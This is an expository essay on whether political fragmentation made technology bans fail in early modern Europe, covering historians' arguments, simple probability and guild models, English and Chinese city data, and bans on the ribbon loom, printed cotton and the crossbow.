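# Political Fragmentation and the Failure of Technology Bans

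## The claim that divided states could not keep a technology banned

Political fragmentation, the division of a connected region among several independent governments, is one of the oldest explanations for Europe's economic rise. Rulers, guilds and churches in early modern Europe often tried to suppress new techniques and ideas. Historians such as Eric Jones and Joel Mokyr argue that these attempts failed because no single government ruled the continent, so inventors and heretics could move to a state that allowed what their own had banned. In a unified empire, where one government rules most of a region and has no close rival of equal strength, they had nowhere else to go, and a ban could last. This argument from economic history has lately entered the debate over whether governments could halt work on advanced AI.

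Suppose that two princes rule opposite banks of a river, and a papermaker on the west bank invents a mill that needs half the usual workers. The other papermakers complain, and the western prince bans the mill. The inventor crosses the river and builds it on the east bank, where the prince is glad to have a new taxpayer. Within a few years, cheap eastern paper is being smuggled west, the western workshops are losing customers, and the western prince is losing revenue. He can repeal the ban or accept the loss, but he cannot make his neighbour ban the mill too, as an emperor ruling both banks could have done.

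The story illustrates four mechanisms. *Exit* is the papermaker's move: inventors, scholars or investors go to a place that allows their work. *Leakage* is the night traffic, in which banned goods, books or methods come back across the border. *Rivalry* is the pressure on the western prince, whose state loses revenue or power to states that allow the technique. The *absence of a common authority* means that no body can make all governments ban the same thing at once, so each ban binds only one jurisdiction among several. A writer can accept one mechanism and doubt the others, and the people who developed the argument over nearly three centuries relied on different ones.

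### Hume, Kant and Gibbon

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742) that nothing favours learning more than a number of neighbouring independent states that trade and deal with one another. Such states try to outdo each other, but he put more weight on how small territories limit both a government's power over its subjects and a reputation's authority over people's minds. A large state can oppress one distant province while the rest take no notice, whereas in a small state everyone soon hears of the injustice. A doctrine that sweeps through one country is challenged abroad, because jealous neighbours examine it before they accept it.

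Hume's contrasting case was China, a vast empire with one language and one law, where the teaching of Confucius spread everywhere and nobody had the courage to dispute it. In his account, deference protected that teaching without any emperor having to ban its rivals. He comes closer to describing suppression when he calls the medieval Church one large state under one head, which admitted only Aristotle's philosophy to its schools. But one of his European examples contradicts the later argument, because division slowed the spread of a new idea. The French had taken up Descartes's philosophy with enthusiasm, and foreign critics checked its progress by finding its weak sides. Hume was also writing about learning and taste, not machines, so he anticipated the claim about bans more than he made it.

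Immanuel Kant added rivalry to the argument in *Idea of a Universal History* (1784). He argued that states now stood in such close relations that none could "pause or slacken in its internal civilisation without losing power and influence" to the rest. If a ruler restricts what citizens may do, trade and industry suffer, which weakens the state against its rivals. Ambitious rulers therefore lift the restrictions out of self-interest, even if they are neither tolerant nor wise. Kant did not expect this situation to last. He predicted that wars, and the cost of preparing for them, would drive states into a federation with combined power and common laws. Such a federation would be the common authority that Europe lacked, though Kant did not discuss whether it might forbid a technique.

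Edward Gibbon, in *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West*, counted twelve kingdoms, three commonwealths and many smaller states in the Europe of his day. He argued that having so many rulers made it more likely that some would be able, and that the "emulation of so many active rivals" sped up the progress of knowledge and industry. Under Rome, the happiness of a hundred million people had depended on the merit of one or two men. *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* (Mokyr 2005) quotes another passage, in which Gibbon remarked that the victim of a modern tyrant would easily find refuge and a new fortune abroad, whereas the Roman empire had "filled the world".

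Gibbon also observed that the most necessary arts, such as making fire, working metal and growing grain, outlived Rome because they need neither great talent nor a large organisation, so each village can keep them going by itself. Later writers on the subject tend to overlook this. A technique may survive hostile governments because it is simple, however many states there are, so not every failed ban is evidence that political fragmentation makes bans fail.

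French writers of the period made a version of the argument based on money. AdamSmithWorks' *Institutional Competition and the Scottish Enlightenment* credits Montesquieu with seeing that mobile wealth forced princes to govern more wisely than they had intended. It credits Turgot with extending the idea in 1778 to people, who could now escape a bad government by sailing to America. The vocabulary changed over time. The economist Roland Vaubel, quoted by the American free-market foundation FEE, observes that Hume wrote of jealousy, Kant of rivalry and Gibbon of emulation, and that the sociologist Max Weber was the first to write of competition. In Weber's account, states competed for mobile capital, and its owners dictated the terms.

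### The tax base or the failure to coordinate

Eric Jones, a British economic historian, turned these remarks into a theory of long-run growth in *The European Miracle* (1981). He called Europe's lasting set of competing states, which traded with, copied and fought one another, a "states system". Mises Wire, the online magazine of a libertarian institute, reproduces passages in which Jones describes a "latent competition between states" and credits freedom of movement with spreading good practice between countries. The American economist Douglass North made a similar argument the same year. In Mokyr's summary of the two, states competed for tax bases and the best citizens, and had to avoid alienating them. Governments therefore usually taxed successful people with some restraint, and they often recruited skilled craftsmen and sponsored the transfer of techniques from more advanced countries.

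Karayalcin (2008), in *Divided We Stand, United We Fall*, called this the Hume-North-Jones mechanism. Where the tax base can move, rulers have to offer more secure property rights. An empire limits its subjects' chances to leave, so its ruler has a captive tax base. The mechanism depends entirely on exit and on rivalry between states. A ban on a profitable machine is one of many ways a ruler might drive taxpayers out, and Jones and North were at least as interested in confiscation.

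Mokyr accepts that the states system mattered but disputes the account of how it worked. Britain, the most successful economy, was also among the most heavily taxed, and most of the taxes Europeans paid in the early years funded wars caused by political and religious division. Competition also did not consistently lead governments to keep their most creative citizens. In his view, the states system mattered because no power in Europe was strong enough to impose its orthodoxy on the whole market for ideas. He calls the result a "coordination failure in the suppression of innovation".

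The argument is that silencing a heterodox thinker for good required all the authorities within reach to agree on which orthodoxy to defend and then act together. Only the Catholic Church might have organised this, but after the Reformation it had no power over the Protestant countries and less than before over France. Conservatives also quarrelled among themselves. In the 1550s Pope Paul IV alienated the Habsburgs, the main Catholic power, and denounced Cardinal Reginald Pole, the leader of the Catholic reaction in England, as a heretic. Thinkers could therefore survive even if no country was especially tolerant. As Victoria Bateman (2016) wrote in a review of Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth*, "no one state could turn off the lights". Hugo Grotius fled the Netherlands and Thomas Hobbes fled England, both to Paris, while French dissidents fled in the other direction.

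Power was also divided within states. Mokyr (2007), in *The Market for Ideas and the Origins of Economic Growth*, points to universities, boroughs, guilds and provincial estates that held powers of their own, so that a person in trouble with one authority could shelter with another. During his trial in Rome, Galileo stayed at the Tuscan ambassador's house, and afterwards he stayed with the archbishop of Siena, who admired him. This complicates the comparison with empires, because if divided power inside a state protects dissenters, the number of governments in a region measures only part of the division Mokyr describes.

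His objection to Jones and North is strong against the idea that competition kept taxes low. It is weaker against Karayalcin's version, since a government can tax heavily and still leave property secure, and investors may care more about security. The tax and coordination arguments also explain the failure of different bans. A prince who forbids a profitable mill loses revenue, which gives him a reason to relent. He loses almost nothing by forbidding the doctrine that the earth moves, so only the coordination argument explains why the doctrine survives his ban.

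The coordination argument also has a gap, because Mokyr's examples are mostly thinkers and their books. He connects them to technology by describing every invention as an act of disrespect, since it implies that one's teachers and parents did things the wrong way and so provokes the same defenders of the status quo. That may explain why people wanted to suppress machines, but it does not show that machines, which need workshops, fuel and trained workers, could cross borders as easily as manuscripts.

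In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), Mokyr used Europe's division into many states to explain how the continent as a whole stayed inventive despite what he named Cardwell's Law, the tendency of any single society to stay technologically creative only for a limited time. *A Culture of Growth* (2016) gave more attention to how banned work escaped across borders. In a VoxEU column based on the book, he recounts how admirers smuggled Galileo's banned works out of Italy for publication in Protestant cities. A Strasbourg edition of the *Dialogo* appeared in 1635, and the *Discorsi* came out in Leiden in 1638. His other case, Spinoza's *Tractatus*, fits less well. Its publisher issued it in Amsterdam with "Hamburg" on the title page to mislead the censors, and he could have done much the same in a unified empire with inattentive officials.

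Walter Scheidel, a historian of the ancient world, made the largest claim in *Escape from Rome* (2019). Heller's *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle* quotes the book at length, including the maxim "without polycentrism, no modernity", where polycentrism means the division of power both between states and within them. Scheidel argues that the more some states adopted methods that strengthened them, the more their rivals had to do the same or fall behind. Empires, in his account, hardly need to ban anything. A government that already holds most of the people and land within reach has little to gain from new methods and much to lose from disorder, so it concentrates on keeping what it has. If that is right, a technique could fail to develop in an empire just because no one in power wanted it, and the absence of failed bans there would not show how strong imperial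 bans were.

### A shared culture, and the price of division

Political division alone cannot be the explanation. Mokyr concedes in the VoxEU column that India and the Middle East had many rulers for much of their history, and Africa had even more, without an industrial revolution. The French sociologist Jean Baechler proposed that political division has to be combined with a common culture, so that independent experiments take place within one intellectual region.

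In Mokyr's economic explanation, a discovery or a book costs a great deal to produce and very little to pass on, so its author needs a large audience. The manufacturer Matthew Boulton told James Watt in 1769 that making Watt's steam engine for three counties only was not worth his while, but that making it "for all the world" was well worth it. Small isolated states would each have offered too few customers, and a single empire would have had too little competition. Europe had competing states and a shared market for ideas much larger than any one ruler's territory. Latin, the classical inheritance and the structure of the Church held that market together, as did, later, the Republic of Letters, the network of scholars who wrote to and read one another across borders.

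Baechler proposed his condition to explain growth, but it also applies to bans. A refugee scholar needs a foreign court that values the same learning, and a smuggled book is useful only to readers who know its language. Where neighbouring states share little, people find it harder to leave and banned knowledge crosses borders more slowly, so a local ban may hold even without an emperor to enforce it.

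The claim's proponents admit that fragmentation did great harm, chiefly through war. Gibbon called Europe's wars "temperate and undecisive contests", but Mokyr finds that picture somewhat exaggerated and cites the French religious wars of 1572 to 1598 and the German war of 1618 to 1648. He grants that the violence at times wiped out whatever benefits the states system had brought. Kant complained that rulers had no money for schools because they had already committed everything to the next war. Scheidel writes that humanity paid "a staggering price for modernity". Governments also competed through mercantilism, the protectionist policy of strengthening the state through tariffs and privileges, which often enriched people with political connections at everyone else's expense. Mokyr concludes that the benefits outweighed all this harm "in the very long run", which implies that many generations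 suffered the harm without seeing the benefits.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writers in this tradition often run together three claims that can be true or false independently of one another:

- Division helped growth.
- Division made bans fail.
- Only a single authority could make a ban hold.

The claim about growth could be true even if no government had ever banned a machine, since competition for taxpayers or military strength might fully explain the growth. It is also the claim most open to rival explanations. Scheidel himself quotes the historian Peer Vries, who challenges those who credit the state or the states system to show "how exactly to connect political power and steam power".

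The claim about bans is narrower and easier to check, because a historian can trace what happened to a particular ban. It does not depend on growth, since a ban could collapse because of a neighbouring state and leave everyone poorer, for instance when the technique was a weapon. A good test has to show that the neighbour caused the ban to fail, rather than lazy officials, a technique that was easy to hide, or a ruler who changed his mind.

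The evidence that proponents offer does not show that only a single authority could keep a technology banned. Mokyr himself says that suppression requires a concerted effort by all authorities, and several governments can make such an effort by agreement. His example of successful suppression is the execution of the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus, whom a church council condemned in 1415. The powers that destroyed Hus acted together without forming one state, and even so his followers in Bohemia went on to fight off several crusades. Mokyr also retells a Roman story in which an inventor offered unbreakable glass to the emperor Tiberius, who made sure that nobody else knew the secret and then had the man killed to protect the profits of his own glassworks. If the story is true, the suppression worked because one man held all the knowledge, and the ruler of a small state could have done the same.

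Whether divided states could keep a technology banned depends on whether a ban must hold everywhere or only within one state's borders. In the river story, the western prince's ban fails at home because the paper comes back. If his guards had sealed the river, the ban would have held on the west bank while the mill spread everywhere else. Early modern Spain came close to this second outcome. Its religious and secular authorities worked closely together and, by Mokyr's account, could keep new entrants out of the market for ideas, which greatly harmed the country's long-run development. One state among many could evidently maintain a prohibition inside its own borders, but it could not keep the forbidden ideas from flourishing in Leiden or London.

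Leakage makes a ban fail at home, while exit undermines it abroad, though the home territory may still obey it. Rivalry connects these outcomes over time, because a ban that holds at home puts the territory at a greater disadvantage each year that its neighbours profit from the technique. This pressure works only on rulers who notice the disadvantage and mind it more than they mind the technique. The absence of a common authority matters most to someone who wants the technique to exist nowhere, and much less to a guild that wants only to protect its own town. A Macmillan world-history textbook uses the stricter standard when it explains that Europe's ocean voyages continued because nobody had the power to order an end to them everywhere.

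## Models of how competition between states defeats a ban

A machine that makes more cloth with fewer workers makes a society richer overall, so it is not obvious why people with power would forbid it. Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, starts with the people who lose from the machine and argues that they usually resist it out of rational self-interest, so historians need not attribute their resistance to superstition or fear of machines.

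Skilled workers have the most to lose from new machines. They learn a trade when young, find it harder to learn another as they age, and cannot sell a skill that a machine has made worthless. Owners of old equipment resist less often, because they can buy the new machines. When steam took away the value of good water-mill sites in Lancashire, the mill owners bought steam engines. Other opponents dislike the noise and discipline of a factory, fear for their village, or worry about damage to air and water that nobody owns.

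The winners could pay the losers and still be better off, but Mokyr thinks they rarely do so directly. It is hard to tell who has lost and how much, people who expect payment have less reason to adapt, and the winners do not easily organise to pay. The losers also achieve little by refusing to buy, since others can still do so. They therefore try to move the decision out of the market and into a guild, a court, a parliament or the street.

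Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, had already put this idea into a formula:

G = αG_M + βG_D + (1 − α − β)G_V

- G is the society's decision about a new technique, where 1 means that it adopts the technique and 0 that it does not.
- G_M is the answer the market would give, which is 1 if firms can profit from the technique.
- G_D is the answer of some smaller body that holds the power to decide. Mokyr's examples are a parliament, a panel of experts, a court, a dictator and a violent mob.
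- G_V is the answer of a referendum with one vote per person.
- α and β are the shares of cases that go to the market and to the smaller body. They add up to 1 at most, and whatever remains goes to the voters.

Suppose a new loom is profitable, so G_M is 1, but the king's council and the voters both oppose it, so G_D and G_V are 0. If the market decides 70% of cases (α = 0.7), G is 0.7, and such a technique has a 70% chance of adoption. If the weavers then persuade the king to require a licence for every new kind of loom, and α falls to 0.2, the chance of adoption falls to 20%, although nobody has changed their mind about the loom. Mokyr therefore separates the struggle over the rules from the struggle within them. Losers first try to reduce α, and then try to win over whoever decides instead.

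Whether opponents of a technology succeed depends partly on how well they can organise. Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, observes that a compact group with an old trade and experience acting together has an advantage over consumers, who each gain only a little from the new technology. But British handloom weavers rioted in the 1820s and failed to slow the power loom, while farm labourers, who were more scattered, did slow the spread of threshing machines. The attitude of the authorities is crucial because the fight takes place outside the market. Mokyr also warns against treating all resistance as a loss to society. Most inventions fail, and some that succeeded commercially, such as asbestos and leaded petrol, probably did more harm than good.

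The formula describes one society and leaves out its neighbours, but Mokyr accounts for them through trade. If foreign cloth can enter freely, a council can no longer protect its weavers from the loom by banning it at home. This is the simplest form of leakage. Mokyr credits Britain's loyalty to free trade with limiting what opponents of new techniques could achieve there in the later nineteenth century. But he grants that a country could be open to innovation without free trade. Britain was protectionist until the 1840s and the United States was highly protectionist late in the century, and both were very open to innovation at the time.

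### Cardwell's Law as a process of chance

Mokyr (1994), in *Cardwell's Law and the Political Economy of Technological Progress*, asked what happens when a society goes through this conflict repeatedly. He used a computer simulation based on urn models, which represent chance by drawing balls from a container whose contents change as the draws go on, so earlier draws can alter the odds of later ones.

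In the simulation, successful inventions appear, groups that expect to lose from them put pressure on the political system, and the outcome depends partly on chance. Institutions then adapt, so each round affects the next. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy ends up in technological stagnation and can never leave it, which mathematicians call an absorbing barrier. This drift towards stagnation is Cardwell's Law. When Mokyr let several economies compete, the law no longer held for the group as a whole, even if it held for each economy separately.

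A much simpler process than Mokyr's shows how such a result can arise. Suppose that an economy is open to new techniques, but that each decade there is a 5% chance that opponents of those techniques take control and close it for good. After two centuries the economy has a 36% chance of still being open, after five centuries 8%, and after a thousand years less than 1%. With almost any other figure in place of 5%, the economy still closes eventually. The single economy stagnates because of the assumption that nothing inside it can reverse a closure.

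If twelve such economies have no contact with one another, all of them still close eventually, but it takes longer. The chance that at least one is still open is about 62% after five centuries and 7% after a thousand years. Suppose instead that the economies are in contact, and that a closed one has a 20% chance per decade of reopening while at least one neighbour is open, because its ruler sees the neighbour's profits or its exiles come home with new skills. Each economy then spends about a fifth of its time closed, and the chance that all twelve are closed in a given decade is roughly four in a billion.

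In a model of this kind, political fragmentation can make it unlikely that every economy closes at the same moment, and it can allow closed economies to reopen. Over a long enough period the reopening matters more, because without it all twelve economies eventually close. Historians who credit Europe's division with keeping the continent inventive therefore need to show that open states really did revive closed ones, and the simulation cannot supply that evidence. Mokyr claims only that its result is consistent with the view that political competition may favour technological progress.

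### Twelve states and one authority

Both versions with many economies include no power that could close all of them together. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each government bans a certain technique with probability 0.9. If one government rules the whole region, it blocks the technique 90% of the time. If twelve states decide independently, the technique is blocked everywhere only if all twelve ban it, which has a probability of 0.9 to the power 12, or about 28%. The technique therefore survives about 72% of the time, even though each of the twelve governments is as likely to ban it as the single one, because only one of them has to allow it.

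Now suppose that half the time all twelve states follow one authority, such as a church or a dominant ally, which bans with probability 0.9. The other half of the time they decide independently as before. The chance of a complete ban is then 0.5 × 0.9 plus 0.5 × 0.28, or about 59%. Five fully independent states would give the same figure, so the shared authority raises the chance of a complete ban as much as removing seven of the twelve states would. Adding states would lower that chance only to a limited extent. Even with a hundred states it would stay at 45% or more, because half the time they would all follow the same authority.

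Both the number of governments and the correlation between their decisions thus matter. Mokyr's account of the Reformation fits this calculation well, since fewer of Europe's rulers took instruction from Rome afterwards. Even without a common authority, rulers who went to the same schools, fear the same rebels or copy one another's laws may all ban the same thing. Conversely, an empire can behave like several states if its provincial governors ignore orders from the capital.

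A ban also has to last. If governments decide afresh on three occasions, a single government has a 73% chance of blocking the technique every time, while the chance that all twelve independent states do so is about 2%. This helps explain why a region can have many successful local bans but hardly any lasting ones that cover the whole region.

The calculation concerns only whether the technique exists somewhere. It assumes that each state decides independently of the others, so predicting whether the states that banned the technique will abandon their bans requires a model that includes rivalry between states.

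### Why a guild gives way

*Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (Desmet, Greif and Parente, working paper 2018, final version 2020) models when craftsmen would stop resisting a labour-saving technique. In the model, this depends on how easily producers in one city can take customers from another.

The model has two identical cities, East and West, each with farmland around it. Artisans make a range of industrial goods, each in many varieties, such as different colours or textures of cloth. Every household has a favourite variety but will switch to a similar one if it is cheap enough. The old method needs skilled artisans. The new method produces more per worker and can use unskilled labour from the countryside, but it has a large fixed cost. Sending goods to the other city uses up part of their value.

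The new method takes over only after profits pass two thresholds. At the *adoption threshold*, a firm sells enough for the gain from the new method to cover the method's fixed cost. At the *buy-out threshold*, the firms of one industry in one city would together earn enough to compensate that industry's artisans for their lost wages.

When profits are below the adoption threshold, no firm wants the new method, so nobody needs to resist it. When profits are between the adoption threshold and the higher buy-out threshold, firms want the method but cannot afford to buy out the artisans, who form a guild and block it. Once profits reach the buy-out threshold, the guild has no reason to exist and the method spreads.

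A larger city and cheaper transport both help firms reach the adoption threshold. In a bigger market the varieties are closer substitutes, so firms have lower markups and must grow to survive, and a larger firm can spread the fixed cost over more output. But if the cities do not trade with each other, they never reach the buy-out threshold, however much their own populations grow.

An example with invented figures shows why. A city with no outside trade spends £1,000 a year on cloth, which pays 100 weavers £10 each, while an unskilled labourer earns £7.50. Mills replace the looms, and cloth becomes cheaper. The model assumes that households spend a fixed share of their income on each good, so the city buys more cloth but still spends £1,000 on it. To make the larger quantity, the mills hire 120 labourers for £900, which leaves a profit of £100. Even if the owners gave all of it to the weavers,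 each would get £1 on top of the £7.50 he can now earn as a labourer. The total of £8.50 is less than the £10 he earned before, so the guild refuses. In a city twice the size, the profit and the number of weavers would both double, so each weaver would still end up with £8.50.

If the cities trade, the mills can also sell to the other city, where weavers still work by hand. If they win £400 of business there, they take in £1,400, pay 150 labourers £1,125 and keep £275. That is enough to give each weaver £2.75 on top of his £7.50, which is more than he earned before, so the guild gives way. The money that ends its resistance comes from business taken from the other city's weavers. Competition between the cities can therefore defeat the guild's resistance even if no inventor or investor moves from one to the other.

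The proof relies on households spending a fixed share of income on each good and on each industry being a small part of the economy. Without these assumptions, growth in a city's own market could weaken a guild somewhat. Desmet and colleagues argue that competition between cities would still weaken it more.

An earlier model by Thomas Holmes and James Schmitz (1995) also showed that trade between areas can eliminate resistance. Mokyr cites it to argue that an open economy limits what opponents of a technique can achieve. The model fits an old guild town that loses business to a countryside without guilds. But according to Desmet and colleagues, it does not explain how an economy escapes once both regions are blocking a technique, as they would under a complete ban. They answer that the first city to adopt the technique can win enough business to pay off its guild. They do not consider what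 happens once the other city has mills too. The first city then loses its lead and the extra sales that paid for the weavers' consent. A guild that foresaw this might hold out longer than their model implies.

The idea of a buy-out also fits poorly with Mokyr's remark that winners seldom compensate losers directly. Desmet and colleagues interpret it broadly, as standing for several ways in which profits helped to break resistance. These include English poor relief, which local taxes paid for and which eased the losses of displaced workers, as well as hiring guards for the factories, going to court and lobbying the government for troops. But a few guards may cost much less than the lost wages of a whole trade, so if employers relied mainly on force, resistance could have collapsed long before profits reached the buy-out threshold.

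### Testing the model on English cities

Desmet and colleagues measure competition by how far producers in an average English city had to go to find as many customers in other cities as they had at home. The distance fell from 93 kilometres in 1400 to 44 in 1700 and 21 in 1800. Industrialisation may have caused part of the later fall by adding factory towns between existing cities, but it cannot explain the earlier fall. Some episodes also fit the theory. In the West of England, for example, cloth workers gave up their opposition to a finishing machine when mills using it in a neighbouring county took their trade.

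The statistical test uses a count of 4,212 English patents from 1620 to 1823, which Bennet Woodcroft of the British Patent Office compiled by county in the 1850s. It covers 38 counties around 1700, 1750 and 1800, counting twenty years of patents for each date. The test compares each county's patents with the population of other cities within reach of the county's own cities, giving less weight to distant ones. It controls for the county's urban population and the general rise in patenting.

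Counties whose cities faced more competition had more patents. The relation was weaker but still statistically significant when the test compared each county only with itself at other dates, which removes any fixed advantage a county such as Middlesex may have had. Total market size, which includes a city's own inhabitants, had either no significant relation to patents or a negative one. The model predicts this contrast because, in the model, access to other cities' customers ends resistance.

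However, the test is only indirect evidence for the mechanism. Patents show where people invented things, while the model is about where firms adopted them, and Desmet and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume the two went together. No variable in the test measures guilds or bans. People in a cluster of towns might also patent more because they learn from one another, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody had ever tried to stop a machine.

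The other test is a calibration, which means choosing a model's numbers to match some known facts and then checking the model against others. The researchers took transport costs from surviving records of trade in grain, wine and woollens, the productivity gain from the making of woollen cloth between 1781 and 1796, and the fixed cost from the returns of a textile mill, Bean Ing, between 1792 and 1812. They assumed that the new method had been available since 1400, and set the numbers so that guilds began to block it in 1600. They then added the later growth of English cities and the shrinking distances between them.

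In the calibrated model, resistance ends when the average city reaches 2.8 times its size in 1400, which happened in 1822. Parliament abolished the guilds' privileges in 1835, after many guilds had dissolved. If distances between cities had stayed as they were in 1400, the average city would have needed about 65,000 inhabitants to end resistance, instead of about 32,000.

The model's adoption date of 1822 shows only that the mechanism gives a date in roughly the right period, though a model this simple could hardly do much better. Desmet and colleagues start from the premise that competition became intense enough for the guilds to stop resisting in the middle of the eighteenth century, some seventy years earlier. The Bean Ing mill, which supplied one of the model's numbers, was already earning returns from the new methods thirty years before the model allows any city to adopt them.

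### The prediction for China

China is the more interesting case for the argument about empires, because it had far more people than England and a single government. Its cities were also about as large as England's in the late eighteenth century. They were much further apart, as the estimates of Desmet and colleagues show:

| | England | China |
|---|---|---|
| Average city size, 1776 | 30,500 | 31,000 |
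| People in other cities within 20 km, 1776 | 26,600 | 7,000 |
| Distance to as many customers as at home, 1700 | 44 km | 71 km |
| Distance to as many customers as at home, 1776 | 37 km | 54 km |
| The same distance at the latest date | 21 km (1850) | 53 km (1893) |

At the distances between Chinese cities, the calibrated model requires an average city of about 38,000 people before guilds stop blocking new technology. The average in 1893 was about 31,000, so the model predicts that resistance would continue into the twentieth century, as it did. Chinese craft guilds began to disband early in that century, and the last of them disappeared only after the Communist victory in 1949. The 1893 figures come from a survey that grouped cities into broad size classes. Figures for earlier years are estimates based on the growth of the surrounding prefectures, but the main prediction does not use them.

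The model poorly predicts when guilds appeared in China. It implies that Chinese cities were large enough for technology-blocking guilds before 1700, yet most of the craft guilds in the records date from after 1850. Desmet and colleagues explain that the major labour-saving machines reached China from abroad only after the First Opium War ended in 1842, so guilds had nothing to block before then. This is reasonable, but it conflicts with the assumption behind their English calibration that the new method was always available. They also leave open why China did not invent such machines itself, which is a large part of what the argument about empires is meant to explain.

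The competing units in this work are cities within one state. England and China were each a single state, so the number of governments cannot explain the difference between them in the model. The difference comes from the distance between cities. On this evidence, local bans would also have failed in a unified empire with closely spaced trading cities, and a continent of many small states with poor roads might have kept its bans for centuries. The model supports the general idea that competition between jurisdictions undermines bans, but it only indirectly supports Jones's claim about a system of sovereign states.

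The model assumes that a guild's power stops at the edge of its city and that no king or emperor can extend the ban to the next one. Real central governments could do so. An English law of 1551 prohibited gig mills, which raised the nap on woollen cloth, and according to Mokyr the authorities enforced it until late in the eighteenth century. He argues that Britain's advantage in the Industrial Revolution came less from weak resistance than from a government that consistently sided with innovators. Competition between cities can defeat a ban only while the government above them allows it. A sovereign who sides with the guilds replaces the cities' separate decisions with a single one, as the common authority did in the example of the twelve states.

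Losers can also bring about such a change from below. Desmet and colleagues expect guilds to try to extend their reach over several cities as competition between cities grows. They point to trade unions, which organised nationally and sometimes internationally as industrialisation went on. Competition between jurisdictions therefore gives opponents of a technique a reason to unite across borders, and a model that holds their reach fixed omits this response. The researchers suggest applying their model to competition between states, but did not do so themselves.

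### Rulers who fear for their own position

The guilds in these models want to protect their incomes. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson doubt that this is enough to explain the bans that did the most damage. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), they point out that a group strong enough to block a profitable technique could instead allow it and tax the people who gain. The group would block it only if the technique also threatened its power, because then it could not count on collecting the tax.

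Their later paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), models this as a ruler's choice. An innovation increases output and therefore the ruler's income, but it also upsets the existing political order and makes it easier for a challenger to take over, which they call the "political replacement effect". The ruler chooses between a larger income that he may lose and a smaller, safer one.

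Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year and has a 95% chance of staying in power if he blocks railways. If he allows them, he would collect 120 but have only a 70% chance of staying. On average he can expect 95 from blocking and 84 from allowing, so he blocks. Now a neighbour builds railways and can move an army to his border in days. Without railways of his own, his chance of survival falls to 60%, and he can expect only 60 from blocking. If allowing them still gives him a 70% chance, he can expect 84, so he allows them even though he fears his subjects as much as before.

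Acemoglu and Robinson apply their model to the nineteenth century, when the landed elites of Russia and Austria-Hungary held back industry while Britain and Germany industrialized. Russia's government began to promote industry after it lost the Crimean War. In their account, an outside threat leads a ruler to allow industry because he fears losing his throne, so a neighbour that grows rich but poses no danger has much less effect.

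In this model, rulers are most likely to block innovation when they have a good deal of power and reason to think that they could lose it. A ruler whose position no innovation could threaten has nothing to fear and may as well collect the extra revenue. One who already faces strong competition at home has little advantage left to protect and may need the innovation to survive. This complicates the comparison between Europe and the empires. An emperor without serious foreign rivals lacks the pressure that changed Russian policy, but if his throne is safe he also lacks the motive to block. Scheidel expects empires to be indifferent to new methods, whereas in this model an emperor's response depends on how safe he feels at home.

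### Assumptions about gains, time and agreement

In each of these models, allowing the technique benefits somebody, and any harm falls on artisans or rulers who would rather not have it. None of them covers a technique that could also harm neighbouring states, which would then have a reason to want it banned everywhere. The models also assume that another jurisdiction can use the technique. In the work on guilds, every city can use the new method from the start, so a ban cannot succeed by keeping knowledge, materials or skilled people from leaving.

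These models largely leave out agreements between states. The calculation with twelve states compares states that decide separately with states that obey one authority. It does not include governments that bargain with one another and check each other's compliance. A successful agreement would have the same effect in the calculation as a single authority. Whether competing states could reach and keep one depends on enforcement, which the models do not cover.

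In the calibration, guilds in competing English cities block a profitable method from 1600 until 1822. Competition eventually ends the ban, but only after more than two centuries, even within one small country. People who wanted only to protect their own livelihoods, or their children's, would have had good reason to consider the ban a success.

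## Bans on machines, goods and weapons in divided Europe

Real bans in Europe seldom went as neatly as the one in the river story. France kept printed cotton illegal for 73 years while its neighbours built up printing industries, and an English law against one cloth-finishing machine stood for more than 250 years. The Church's ban on the crossbow, by contrast, had almost no effect from the start. Five well-known cases look like this in outline:

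| Technique | Who acted, and when | Reason given | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbow | Church council, 1139 | Killing of Christians | Rulers ignored the ban |
| Stocking frame | Elizabeth I, about 1589 (refused a patent) | Hand-knitters' work | The trade grew in England after 1610 |
| Ribbon loom | Dutch authorities from the 1620s; Holy Roman Emperor, 1685 and 1719 | Ribbon weavers' work | Dutch permission in 1661, Saxon in 1765 |
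| Printed cotton, France | Crown, 1686 | Older textile trades; loss of silver | Legal from 1759 |
| Printed cotton, England | Parliament, 1700 and 1721 | Wool and silk trades | Legal from 1774 |

### Orders from an emperor and a pope

The ribbon loom let one worker weave several ribbons at once, so it threatened everyone who wove them singly. According to the best-known story about it, which is probably a legend, the city council of Danzig feared in the late sixteenth century that the loom would make beggars of the weavers, and had its inventor secretly strangled or drowned. Karl Marx repeated the story in *Capital*. It goes back to a book that the Italian abbot Secondo Lancellotti published in Venice in 1636, which cites a man who said he had seen the loom in Danzig some fifty years earlier. This is weak evidence, since the account is second-hand and was first printed half a century later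 in a distant city. The story also closely resembles the Roman tale of Tiberius and the unbreakable glass.

The better-documented bans came later. Ribbon weavers in Leiden rioted against the loom in the 1620s, and the town council prohibited it. The Dutch States General restricted it in several decrees and then permitted it under conditions in 1661. Cologne banned it in 1676, and the Holy Roman Emperor forbade it throughout Germany in 1685. Charles VI renewed the order in 1719. Saxony did not openly allow the loom until 1765.

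The loom flourished in Basel, which had left the Empire under the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 and could disregard the Emperor's orders. The Historisches Museum Basel credits refugees from the Netherlands and France with starting the city's silk-ribbon industry early in the seventeenth century. Around 1670 the city's weavers rebuilt a loom designed by Emanuel Hoffmann, a wool weaver from Haarlem, and finally gained an advantage over their French competitors. Cottagers in the surrounding countryside worked the looms. Epstein and Prak's *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* records that ribbon weavers in Augsburg, inside the Empire, went into decline. The ban may not have been the only cause.

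This is the closest of the five cases to the river story, since people and a design both crossed borders to a place that allowed them. But Germany, unlike Europe as a whole, had something like a common authority. The Emperor could issue a ban for hundreds of territories at once, but he could not make them obey it, because he relied on princes and city councils to carry out his orders, and any of them could profit by being lax. Competition from Basel may have persuaded Saxony to change its law, but only after eighty years.

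In 1139 the Second Lateran Council forbade the use of crossbowmen and archers against Christians, on pain of exclusion from the Church. Some historians think the council was targeting dangerous shooting contests rather than war. If the ban did apply to war, it covered almost every ruler in western Europe, but kings went on hiring crossbowmen anyway. Richard I of England, who died of a crossbow wound in 1199, used them in large numbers.

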